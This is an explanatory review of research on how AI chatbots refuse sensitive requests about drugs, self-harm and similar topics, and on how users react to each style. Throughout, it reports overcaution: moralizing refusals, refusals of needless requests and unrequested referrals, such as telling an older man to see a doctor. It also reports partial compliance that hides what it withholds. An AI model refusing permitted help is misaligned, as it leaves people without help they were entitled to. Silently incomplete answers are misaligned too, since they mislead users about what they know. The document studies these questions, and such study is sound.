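# Do redirecting and moralizing refusals help or harm people who ask AI chatbots for sensitive help?

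## What styles of refusal do chatbots use, and what would show that one helps?

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about matters they may not want to raise with a doctor or a friend, including suicide and self-harm, drugs, sex, eating disorders and urges to hurt someone. Chatbots often decline these requests. A refusal here means any reply that does not give the user what they asked for, whether or not the chatbot says it is refusing.

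Chatbots refuse in several ways. Some replies judge the request morally, some refer the person to a professional, some tell the person to do something else, and some simply say no. Companies train their models to refuse to keep them from giving out information that could hurt the user or others, but also accept that refusing has downsides. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. It also warns against teaching a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, because the model might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. For restricted categories, OpenAI's published rules for its models (2025) call for either refusal or "safe completion", its term for a reply that the model is trained to make as helpful as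 safety limits allow.

Developers can apparently change how a chatbot refuses separately from how often it refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, altered the internal activity of three small open models and found that different alterations raised the refusal rate in much the same way but produced differently worded refusals. So a company that wants its chatbot to decline a request can still choose how it declines.

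No published study appears to have measured how a chatbot's style of refusal affects later harm to the user. Much of the relevant evidence concerns human helpers, so applying it to chatbots requires a further inference.

### Four styles and two replies to compare them with

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to drink alcohol while taking MDMA (ecstasy). The table shows a reply in each of the four styles of refusal, followed by the two kinds of reply used for comparison.

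| Style | What defines it | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moralizing refusal | Presents the request, or the person making it, as morally wrong | "Taking illegal drugs is wrong and irresponsible. I won't help you do it." |
| Referral | Recommends a person or service outside the conversation | "I can't advise on that. Please speak to a pharmacist or call a drugs helpline." |
| Prescribed alternative | Tells the person to do something else instead | "I can't advise on that. Leave the drug at home and plan a sober night with friends." |
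| Bare decline | Gives no reason, referral or alternative | "I can't help with that." |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information, withholds details that the person could act on | "Mixing them is riskier than taking either alone. It puts extra strain on the heart and can hide how drunk you are." |
| Safe completion | Helps as far as the safety limits allow | "It's safest not to mix them, because the drug can hide how drunk you are. I won't suggest amounts, but if anyone gets very hot, confused or collapses, call emergency services at once." |

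A refusal moralizes when it passes judgment on the person asking, whatever its tone. "Responsible people don't do this" is moralizing, but a health warning such as "this combination can make you ill" is not. Many real sentences fall between the two, which makes moralizing refusals hard to count.

A referral counts as a refusal only when it replaces the answer, not when a chatbot answers the question and adds a helpline number at the end. For the evidence on human services, it also matters whether a referral is active, meaning that the helper makes the connection or starts the care, as when a nurse dials the clinic and hands over the phone. A chatbot that prints a number leaves all of that to the person, who may be drunk, frightened or short of money.

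Partial compliance and safe completion overlap because "partial compliance" describes a response, while "safe completion" describes a way of training a model. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) introduced safe completion in the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They trained a model to choose among a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a courteous refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives. They use "safe-completion" for both the high-level guidance and the whole approach. A model trained this way may produce what a reader would call partial compliance, a prescribed alternative, or a complete answer.

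Researchers also disagree about what partial compliance is. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reply that looks cooperative but stays deliberately vague, without saying that anything is missing. Such a reply goes against Anthropic's rules, which let Claude decline without giving reasons but ask it to make clear where it is not helping, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The difference could matter for the MDMA question, since someone who reads a short list of risks without knowing that the chatbot held some back may think the list is complete.

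Real replies seldom use only one style. Yuan and colleagues present, as a model of safe completion, GPT-5's reply to a user who asked for technical details of igniting fireworks. GPT-5 declined, said that the information could enable harm, referred the user to a licensed professional and the relevant safety standards, and offered to draft a checklist instead. A referral can also imply a judgment. One chatbot, asked for instructions on injuring somebody, added that a person with thoughts of harming others should see a mental health professional. A user who had asked for some other reason could well hear that as an accusation.

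### How models refuse in practice

That last reply comes from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the most detailed survey of how chatbots decline. Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models, four of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 16 versions in all. They then coded the 3,200 responses. Of the prompts, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set built to study refusals, and 68 came from a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, hate, sexual content, specialized advice, and suicide and self-harm.

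Linguists who study how people turn each other down treat a refusal as a threat to "face", the self-image that a person presents to others, and they look at how speakers soften or sharpen it. Li and colleagues built their coding on this idea, in three layers:

- The action layer records whether the reply delivered all, part or none of what the user requested, whatever the reply claims about itself. Only replies that delivered none of it go on to the other layers.
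- The rationale layer gives each refusal one main reason: none stated, inability, the company's rules, or ethics. The ethics category includes harm and illegality. If a reply offers several reasons, the coder takes the one closest to the phrase that does the refusing.
- The form layer records whether the refusal is explicit or left to inference, and which of 11 features come with it. Apology, empathy, moral evaluation and the offer of an alternative are among them, and one reply can have several.

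A chatbot might answer the MDMA question with "I can't help with that, because taking illegal drugs is wrong. Is there something else I can do for you?" This reply refuses explicitly, gives an ethical reason and provides none of the requested help. It also judges the request negatively and offers an alternative.

Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed almost perfectly. A language model, GPT-5.5, then coded the full set. It matched the human codes well on the action and the rationale, but less well on some features of form.

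The models complied fully with 17% of the prompts and partly with 4%. They refused 77% in words, and the provider's filter blocked the reply to another 2%, so a user would have seen no text from the model. Among the worded refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited company rules, 1% cited inability, and 23% gave no reason. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. An alternative was offered in 55% of refusals and actually supplied in 39%; these groups overlap.

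These figures are not the shares of the four styles. A chatbot that declines "because this could hurt you" is coded as giving an ethical reason, even though it condemns nobody. The code for negative stance is closer to a moralizing refusal, since it applies only when a reply presents the request or the intention behind it as wrong, inappropriate, harmful or illegal. When each model's rate is weighted by its number of refusals, about 62% of refusals overall have that code. Even this may overcount moralizing, because a reply that only calls an act harmful also gets the code.

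The 23% without a reason is also too high as a count of bare declines. One of the worked examples that Li and colleagues gave their coding model is a reply to someone who asked about ending their life. The reply expressed sorrow, said that there was hope and named a crisis line, but it counts as a refusal without a reason. The 55% figure for alternatives includes stock closing lines such as "is there anything else?" A prescribed alternative is closer to what the researchers call a normative suggestion, in which the chatbot presents another course of action as better than the one the user asked about. Normative suggestions appeared in roughly 36% of refusals, by the same weighting, but the coding is unreliable, since a second coding model found only 6 of the 20 cases that the human coders had identified.

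This scheme has no separate code for referral, but Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured it in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, including newer models than those Li and colleagues tested. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The chatbots made a referral in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in their first reply, and nearly all of the first referrals named a specific resource such as a crisis line. The researchers defined referral broadly, counting advice to contact a trusted friend or stay near another person. The simulated users were also disclosing distress, whereas most prompts in the refusal survey demanded harmful output. Referral is close to universal when users disclose suicidal thoughts, but it remains unclear how common it is when someone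 asks about drugs or disordered eating.

Li and colleagues found that refusals about suicide and self-harm showed the most empathy and apology and the least moral evaluation of any category, but about 40% of them still evaluated the request negatively. The researchers find this worrying because people with such thoughts often already feel shame, and clinical guidance in Britain calls for a non-judgmental attitude. Only 15 of the 200 prompts fell in this category, and some of the models were old by 2026. The study is therefore good evidence that chatbots moralize to people who ask about self-harm, but it gives at best a rough estimate of how often.

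Refusal style also varies a great deal between models and has changed quickly. The table gives some of the rates Li and colleagues report, as percentages of each model's refusals.

| Model | No reason given | Negative evaluation | Alternative offered | Alternative supplied | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 55 | 52 | 66 | 40 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 61 | 85 | 39 | 4 |
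| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 88 | 76 | 42 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 82 | 71 | 44 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 91 | 13 | 67 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 11 | 33 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, mostly apologized and said little else, and nearly three quarters of its refusals that gave no reason used identical words. Its successors explain themselves, evaluate the request and steer the user elsewhere. Anthropic's models changed differently, since Claude Opus 3, the oldest in the comparison, already evaluated requests heavily. Both companies' models largely stopped apologizing. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by their early-2024 models and in 0–4% by early 2026. Li and colleagues could not tell whether this was intended or a side effect of other training. The move away from bare refusals does look deliberate, because *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training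 models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead.

The rows are not a fair comparison, because each covers only the prompts that model refused, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far fewer than Llama 3.1 8B. But the general pattern held when the researchers repeated the exercise with 13 of the models and a partly new set of 262 prompts.

Li and colleagues' survey shows that moral evaluation is common in the text of refusals. As they acknowledge, they did not show refusals to users or measure any effect on them. Finding out whether moral evaluation harms or helps people would require a different kind of study.

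### Four levels of outcome

Such a study can look for an effect at four levels: how users or graders rate the reply, what the person intends to do after reading it, how they then behave, and what happens to their health as a result. For the person with the MDMA question, the rating might be four stars out of five and the intention might be to skip the alcohol. The behaviour would be what they take on Saturday night, and the health outcome would be how they are on Sunday.

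Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, as ratings show most plainly. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged a series of chatbot replies to factual questions. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. This shows that people can like a reply that serves them badly. It does not show how a person in distress reacts to being turned away, because the questions were general and the refusals had nothing to do with safety. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that participants making sensitive requests preferred full compliance, even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive.

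Graders' ratings can also have a preference for one style of refusal built into the scale. To compare safe completion with older refusal training, Yuan and colleagues had a language model score replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A hard refusal gets a 1 for providing no value, safety education or general guidance on well-being gets a 2, and concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal get a 3. The scale therefore guarantees that a hard refusal scores below one that offers such alternatives. That may be a sensible way to train a product, but the scores can't show which style helps.

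Health researchers know well that people don't always do what they intend to do. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that programmes encouraging people with mental health problems to seek help improved attitudes towards seeking it but did not, on average, lead more people to do so. Someone can sincerely intend to call a clinic and then face a waiting list, a fee or a bad night. Plans about alcohol and drugs are also difficult because people make them while sober but have to follow them while intoxicated.

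Behaviour can change without any gain in health. A person may follow the chatbot's recommendation and reach a service that can't help them. Or they may give up the behaviour the chatbot refused to discuss and take up something worse. Researchers call this displacement, a term that also covers switching to another source of information after the first one refuses. Displacement is hard for companies to detect, because when a user stops typing after a refusal, the log looks the same whether they have gone to bed or to a forum where people will answer any question.

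A refusal can also help someone who dislikes it. A person may resent a reply, give it one star, and still drink less. User ratings are therefore weak grounds for rejecting or adopting a style of refusal.

Few studies measure health outcomes directly, partly because the trials would have to be very large. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would come to serious harm in the month after a conversation, and that a better reply would halve that risk. A trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Researchers can collect ratings from a few hundred people in an afternoon.

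A study's design matters as much as the outcome it measures. An observational study, which compares people who happened to receive different replies, can make referrals look harmful even if they help. Suppose a company's records showed more later crises among users who had received repeated referrals. The referrals might have done harm, but those users would also have been in more danger to start with, because chatbots refer more insistently when the danger looks greater. Nepal and colleagues found that after a simulated user declined help and changed the subject, chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of conversations that had begun with an intention to act, compared with 40% of those that had begun with a passive wish to be dead.

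A randomized trial removes this difficulty by randomly assigning people to replies. The groups then resemble each other on average in severity, age and other traits, including unmeasured ones, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the reply. But volunteers may not resemble people who write to a chatbot in the middle of the night, and people whom a reply drove away may not answer the follow-up survey. For comparisons that no ethics committee would allow, observational studies may be the only evidence available. A careful design also doesn't change the level of outcome a study measures. Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues both ran controlled experiments, but they measured only what participants thought and felt about the replies.

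### What human helpers can and cannot teach

Doctors, counsellors and drug workers had to choose between judging, referring, redirecting and informing long before chatbots did, and researchers have measured the later behaviour and health of some of their clients. Four practices come up repeatedly in that research.

Harm reduction means lowering the damage done by a risky behaviour without requiring the person to stop. For example, needle exchanges give sterile equipment to people who inject drugs, and drug-checking services tell people what is in a pill. A chatbot taking this approach to the MDMA question would say that not mixing it with alcohol is safest, then explain what lowers the risk for someone who will drink anyway.

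Safe messaging is guidance on how to speak publicly about suicide in ways that avoid imitation and encourage coping. It is written for journalists and others who address an audience. Its recommendations are to leave out methods, avoid presenting suicide as inevitable or as a solution, and include accounts of people who came through a crisis. It has clear implications for what a chatbot should leave out, but fewer for how to keep talking with one person who is suffering.

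A brief intervention is a structured conversation, often 5 to 30 minutes long, meant to change a health behaviour. Typically a nurse or doctor asks a patient about their drinking, tells them how it compares with lower-risk levels and helps them set a goal. Of the four practices, it looks most like an exchange with a chatbot, at least in length.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it, originally for people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects the answers back and seeks permission before giving advice, on the theory that people who hear a case for change tend to argue against it. A moralizing refusal argues for change, which is almost exactly what counsellors using this method are taught to avoid.

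Results from these practices carry over to chatbots only under certain assumptions. A counsellor who will not discuss something is still in the room, can see how the client reacts and may be able to call next week, whereas a chatbot's user can open a rival product in seconds. Patients in a trial of brief interventions agreed to a conversation about their health, while the chatbot's user asked for one thing and received another. Some differences might favour the chatbot: people may take criticism from a machine less to heart, or tell it things they would hide from a nurse. Whether a finding about human helpers applies to chatbots therefore depends on what produced the effect and whether a chatbot can provide it. A follow-up call or a clean needle, for example, has no chatbot equivalent unless someone builds one.

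## How do users react to each style of refusal?

People who rate chatbot replies generally prefer an answer to any kind of refusal, and they dislike bare declines most. They judged text that chatbots had written, so this finding does not have to be inferred from research on human helpers. But most of them were not in distress at the time, and ratings are only the first of the four levels of outcome. There is much less evidence from people who wanted emotional support, and it is more mixed.

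### Five replies to the same request

Zheng and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of refusal styles, recruiting 480 people in the United States through an online research panel. Each person sent two requests to each of four chatbots, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Before each request, participants read a motive to adopt. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wanted jokes to use against a particular group. The request was worded the same way for both motives, so the chatbot could not tell them apart.

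The researchers had GPT-4o write all the replies in advance, in five styles:

- A direct refusal declined without elaboration, so it was a bare decline.
- An explanation-based refusal declined and gave a reason.
- A redirection declined openly and offered related, safer information.
- Partial compliance gave general information and did not mention that it was leaving anything out.
- Full compliance answered the request.

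Each participant received four full answers and one refusal of each kind. Half of the participants had the requests with malicious motives refused, and the other half had the harmless ones refused. After each reply, participants rated their reactions on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points each kind of refusal raised or lowered the ratings compared with a full answer.

| Reaction | Direct refusal | Explanation | Redirection | Partial compliance |
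|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Satisfaction | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Ethical appropriateness | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Transparency | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Frustration | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
| Feeling disturbed or hurt | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

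Direct refusals did worst on every measure. Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of direct refusals, and explained refusals and redirections fell in between. Participants found explained refusals more transparent and more ethically appropriate than redirections, but slightly less helpful.

Participants in an earlier experiment also disliked bare declines. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated denials across two studies, one about things a chatbot is technically unable to do and one about things its policies forbid. Participants found the baseline denial, a brief no without any reason, the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which seems a better result for redirection than Zheng and colleagues obtained.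 The two findings are compatible because Wester and colleagues compared denials with one another, while the later study compared them with full answers. People can prefer a diverting reply to other refusals and still be disappointed if they wanted an answer.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of moralizing or referral. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o an example of an explained refusal with the reason that the information "could potentially enable harmful activities", so their explained refusals could include a moral reason. However, they did not compare judgmental reasons with neutral ones, and none of their five styles referred the person to a professional.

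*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) provides larger but rougher evidence than the experiments. It analysed almost 50,000 match-ups from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. A language model trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies sorted the refusals by reason. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, and many of their other match-ups ended in ties. Refusals for technical reasons won 16% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these people had chosen their own questions.

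The gap between 8% and 16% doesn't isolate the effect of moralizing, because Pasch's ethical category also covers legal and safety reasons. One of his examples is a plain "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in answer to a question about hacking. People also get technical refusals to different kinds of questions, such as what the gold price is today, where they may already expect to be disappointed.

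Pasch also found that ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or when their wording stayed closer to the request. They won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the request as harmful and 7% when it did not. The filter had not flagged the requests behind 70% of ethical refusals. Pasch gives no separate result for self-harm.

In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. These were not safety refusals, so the result may not carry over to them. If it does, a well-written explanation will do little for someone who is repeatedly refused under the same rule.

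### Why a preferred reply may not be a safe one

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full compliance even in malicious scenarios, such as asking which documents can verify a person's identity in order to impersonate someone. A chatbot trained only on their ratings would learn to answer the impersonator in full. Participants also preferred partial compliance to a bare decline, but anyone who uses these ratings to choose a style of refusal needs another reason to refuse at all.

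The choice of requests limits what the ranking shows. The 20 requests included how vaccines work, how to make a fire without matches and what to do about a wild animal in a suburb. None concerned suicide, self-harm or drugs. The researchers also screened every reply to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so the refusals protected nobody, and participants could probably see that. This may explain why even participants given a malicious role rated the full answer as more ethically appropriate than any refusal. The study is good evidence of how people react to needless refusals, but its results may not apply to someone who asks for information that could get them killed and later feels relieved not to have received it.

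Being refused also seems to have bothered people more when their motive was harmless. Zheng and colleagues report the opposite, but the terms in their regression add up to a drop in satisfaction of 3.9 points for a direct refusal of a harmless request and 3.0 for a malicious one. The other three types of refusal show the same pattern. The discrepancy arises because their model has a separate term for replies that do not suit the motive. Every refusal of a harmless request in this study was such a mismatch, so the term belongs in the total. The corrected result is also more intuitive, since a person with a good reason for asking has more cause to feel wronged.

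Another of the study's main findings was that ratings depended mostly on whether a reply matched the participant's expectations, and hardly at all on the motive. This finding is weaker than it looks because participants scored that match themselves, on the same form and at the same time as their satisfaction. Someone annoyed by a reply is likely to mark it down on both.

Participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues say they could not confirm whether participants kept to the motives they were given. Even those who did had nothing at stake and could go on to the next chatbot whatever the reply. A bare decline still left participants feeling more disturbed or hurt, by 1.6 points on the seven-point scale. The experiment does not measure how someone in crisis would react, though it is reasonable to expect a stronger reaction.

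### Is a vague answer an honest one?

The partial compliance that did well in this study hid the refusal, because Zheng and colleagues had told GPT-4o not to mention any limits. Participants noticed something was missing, since they rated these replies 1.3 points less compliant than full answers, but they rated direct refusals 4.2 points lower than full answers. They also rated the vague replies slightly more transparent than refusals that gave reasons. The question asked how transparent the chatbot seemed about what it chose to disclose, and the vague reply was the least open of the four about this. The rating evidently reflects how open a reply seems, and an evasive reply can seem as open as a frank explanation.

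The researchers defend the approach by citing studies of politeness, in which people use vagueness to avoid straining a relationship. "I'll see what I can do" often means no, and both people know it. But this works because the listener can take the hint. A chatbot normally answers in full, so its user has little reason to suspect that a general reply is a polite no. Missing the refusal does little harm when the request is for jokes or hip-hop lyrics, but much more when it is a question like the one about MDMA and alcohol.

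Neither experiment tested the obvious alternative, an openly limited answer that gives the same general information and adds a sentence about what it leaves out. The closest style in Zheng and colleagues' study is redirection, in which the chatbot admits it is declining and then offers something related. Redirection lowered satisfaction about twice as much as partial compliance did. But it also moved away from the topic, so the lower rating could reflect either the admission or the poorer information.

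Pasch's data are more encouraging, and suggest that people don't mind much when a chatbot states a reservation, provided that it then helps. He separately counted replies that raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task, such as one that said it did not encourage gambling before supplying betting formulas. These won 38% of their match-ups, about the same as ordinary answers, though some of those wins were against outright refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won 27%. After adjusting for the models and for the length and wording of the replies, Pasch found that raising a concern lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points, while an ethical refusal lowered it by 37. However, many of the replies that raised a concern may have given users everything they asked for, and his classifier was trained on only about 100 hand-labelled examples of this type.

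A simple experiment could settle this by giving two groups the same general information, adding a sentence for the second group that says what is missing, and comparing both their ratings and what they believe they know. The second group would probably be slightly less satisfied. Fewer of them might also think they had the whole answer, which arguably matters more than satisfaction when the subject is drugs or self-harm.

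The scoring systems that companies use in training may discourage both versions. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores possible replies so that training can favour the higher-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues gave their five kinds of reply to five publicly available reward models, and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusals, and several put direct refusal first when the request came with a malicious motive. The researchers think this partly explains why chatbots seldom use partial compliance, which was also rare in the survey by Li and colleagues.

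The rankings were inconsistent, however. Two of the reward models ranked full compliance first for openly harmful requests, whatever the motive. A low score for partial compliance may be appropriate, because these replies were evasive by design and a developer who cares about honesty would want evasive replies to score badly. Still, the result suggests that a company that wants useful limited answers can't rely on an off-the-shelf reward model to get them.

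### People who wanted emotional support

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied people with more at stake. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers, then interviewed six of the users and ten professionals. They defined refusal broadly to include both flat statements such as "I can't help with that" and replies that steered the conversation elsewhere.

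In the survey, participants read accounts of refusals and rated the refusals' psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, participants expected refusals to be slightly harmful in the first minutes or hours (3.49 on average) and about neutral over days, weeks or more (4.07).

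These ratings are weak evidence. They varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly two points among users, so a gap of 0.4 between two groups this small could easily be chance. For the long-term figure, participants were also guessing how a refusal would affect the person described, and only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves while seeking support.

The accounts were also skewed towards bad experiences, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. They searched Reddit and the news for chatbot names alongside words such as "deny", "reject" and "stopped working", and condensed 18 incidents into seven scenarios. People rarely post about a refusal that went well, so it is a little surprising that the average ratings were so close to neutral. A more typical set of refusals might have scored higher.

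The interviews are more informative, because users describe what happened to them. One woman, who has a disability and used a chatbot for companionship, said that her first encounter with its safety rules felt awful. She remembered feeling ashamed when it told her "I can't talk about that" or "you're bringing up something inappropriate", and said that many users experience such messages as blaming. Only the second message moralizes, so her account suggests that a bare decline can also shame someone who has been confiding in a chatbot. This makes refusals harder to classify by their text alone.

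Another user, a man over 65, was chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age and mentioned that one drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had not asked for medical advice, and he found the referral insulting: "I know I can see a doctor. I'm not stupid." The chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side, so he trusted it less and wondered what the company would do with what he had said.

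The woman who had felt shame made a similar complaint about prescribed alternatives. She said that suggestions to take a walk or enjoy nature ignored the lives of disabled people and could add to their distress. A chatbot may not know enough about a user to give this kind of advice, and a wrong guess shows the user that it has not understood their situation.

A third user, by contrast, came to approve of the refusal. He had thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and he was angry and sad when it stopped discussing a subject with him. Later he decided that it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and wished he had listened sooner. A satisfaction survey at the moment of refusal would have recorded only his anger. He also considered himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so his gratitude may owe as much to having help nearby as to how the chatbot worded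 its refusal. Another man eventually accepted that the chatbot was trying to be safe, but said he still felt that nobody could help him.

The woman with the disability also preferred hard refusals to soft ones, which seems to contradict the experiments. She said soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but over time she had learned to spot the stock phrases inside seemingly supportive paragraphs. She called this "camouflage" and said it polluted the voice she relied on. With a hard refusal, she at least knew that something she had said had triggered the system. Zheng and colleagues could not have detected this kind of change over time, because each participant saw each kind of refusal only once. People may like a vague reply at first but grow suspicious after seeing many of them, and begin to wonder which other answers have gaps. One user's preference doesn't establish this, but it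 is a good reason to study refusals over weeks of use.

Some users suggested that the chatbot attribute the refusal to its own limits. The same woman liked a message from Replika, a companion app, which apologized and said that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. This avoids blaming the user, but it is misleading if the real reason is a safety rule that learning won't change. Another user proposed wording that is just as gentle and also true, in which the chatbot says that it can make mistakes and doesn't want the person to be hurt by them.

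Professionals mostly supported sending people to human care, though they saw risks. One said that giving out a crisis number can make people feel "like the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought that someone already feeling hopeless would probably conclude that even the AI did not want to help. A third acknowledged this risk but still thought deferring to professionals was the best default, because a distressed person might misread any other reply. These are informed predictions from people who treat patients, not observations of what happened to people after a chatbot turned them away.

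The interviews covered six users, so they can show that a reaction occurs but not how common it is. Several of the most striking remarks come from one woman. The participants were also volunteers, and people who strongly remember being refused are more likely to volunteer for a study about refusals.

### Abrupt refusal as a possible cause of harm

Users in more than one study have complained about chatbots' safety responses. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed people about using chatbots for their mental health. Some described the chatbot as "an emotional sanctuary" but found its safety responses "unpleasant" or "limiting", and one spoke of having to "fight with AI to get empathy". The contrast may be part of the problem, since a curt reply can be more of a shock from a chatbot that has sounded warm and attentive for an hour than from a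 search engine.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025), which quotes these remarks, calls the suspected injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and defines it as psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotionally charged conversation. The harm is "secondary" because the safety measure causes it, much as a medical treatment can have side effects. Ni and Yang propose that it develops in three steps. A person confides in the chatbot and comes to feel safe with it. The refusal then breaks that sense of connection, often when the person most needs it. The person feels rejected or ashamed and becomes less willing to seek help from machines or people.

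The analogy behind this comes from psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment and breaches professional ethics. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, since it shares no goals with the user and has no professional accountability. But they argue that a user's trust in a chatbot can be similar enough to a patient's trust in a therapist for a sudden withdrawal to hurt in a similar way.

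Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis. Their main illustration is a single anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by someone who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. The first two steps fit what Tang and colleagues' interviewees said about losing a friend. No measurements support the last step, in which people become less likely to seek help, and the man who came to think that ChatGPT was right to send him for help is slight evidence against it. The harm of a refusal is also hard to separate from the distress that triggered it, so Ni and Yang say that studies must isolate the effect of how a chatbot refuses from vulnerabilities that people already had.

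They also propose a remedy, the Compassionate Completion Standard, which replaces the sudden stop with a series of steps:

1. Before any crisis, the chatbot explains that it has safety rules and what it will do if a conversation reaches them.
2. When it detects a risk, it slows the conversation down and acknowledges the person's feelings, without cutting them off.
3. It says in plain language that a rule may limit what it can discuss, and asks how the person feels about that.
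4. It offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to a trusted friend or a plan for calling a helpline, and lets the person choose.
5. It makes clear that the limit comes from its own design and is not the person's fault.
6. It helps plan the next step, checks that the plan suits the person, and explains how they can return to the conversation.

Parts of this match what Tang and colleagues' participants asked for, especially the early warning, the choice of options and the absence of blame, but other parts might backfire. The woman who disliked camouflaged refusals could well see the soothing preamble as another attempt to disguise a refusal, and the man who resented being told to see a doctor might dislike being invited to rehearse a phone call. The early explanation and the plain statement of the limit seem safest to adopt first, since they also make the refusal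 easier to recognize.

A greater worry is that the procedure keeps at-risk people talking to a chatbot for longer. A bare decline takes one line, while these steps could take many exchanges, each of which could produce a harmful reply or delay a call to someone who could help in person. Ni and Yang therefore want randomized trials to test whether the compassionate steps prolong dangerous conversations, as well as whether they reduce distress.

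## Does moral judgment change people's behaviour?

A user who reads that taking drugs is irresponsible may resent the chatbot but still decide not to take them. The user might also take them in defiance, or never mention drugs to a chatbot again. No experiment appears to have followed people after a moralizing refusal to find out which reactions are common. The closest evidence comes from research on health messages, counselling and public campaigns, where pressure and confrontation provoke resistance fairly reliably, but their effect on later behaviour is much harder to show.

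### Why a lecture might backfire

The usual explanation for backfire is reactance, the urge to restore one's freedom when it seems threatened, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, when someone makes it harder for people to do something they believe they are free to do, or tries to talk them out of it, they feel driven to win that freedom back. The more the freedom matters to them, the stronger the drive. They may act on it directly, by drinking after reading a message against drinking, or indirectly, by deciding that the speaker is a fool, denying that there is a problem, or turning to a related drug, which would be a form of displacement.

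By this account, even a polite refusal could provoke some reactance, because it makes something harder to do. A moral judgment would add to the threat to the person's freedom, because it implies how they should live. But people do not react to the loss of a freedom they never thought they had, so someone who expected the chatbot to refuse should mind less than someone who expected an answer.

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from the outcome. When a campaign backfired, they blamed reactance, which left no way to prove the explanation wrong. In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen tested several measures in experiments on flossing and student drinking. The measure that best fit the data treated reactance as a blend of anger and negative thoughts. Participants rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry a message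 made them, then write down their thoughts while reading it. Coders count the thoughts that oppose the message. Participants also answer a separate questionnaire on whether the message "tried to make a decision for me", because a message can annoy readers for other reasons, such as bad grammar.

In a typical experiment, two groups read the same health advice in different words. One version uses phrases such as "you must" and "stop the denial", and the other uses "perhaps" or "consider". A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains of 20 studies with 4,942 participants found that the forceful version made people feel more threatened and show more reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) covers 33 studies and puts the correlation between forceful wording and reactance at 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the reader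 of the forceful one would show more reactance about 61% of the time.

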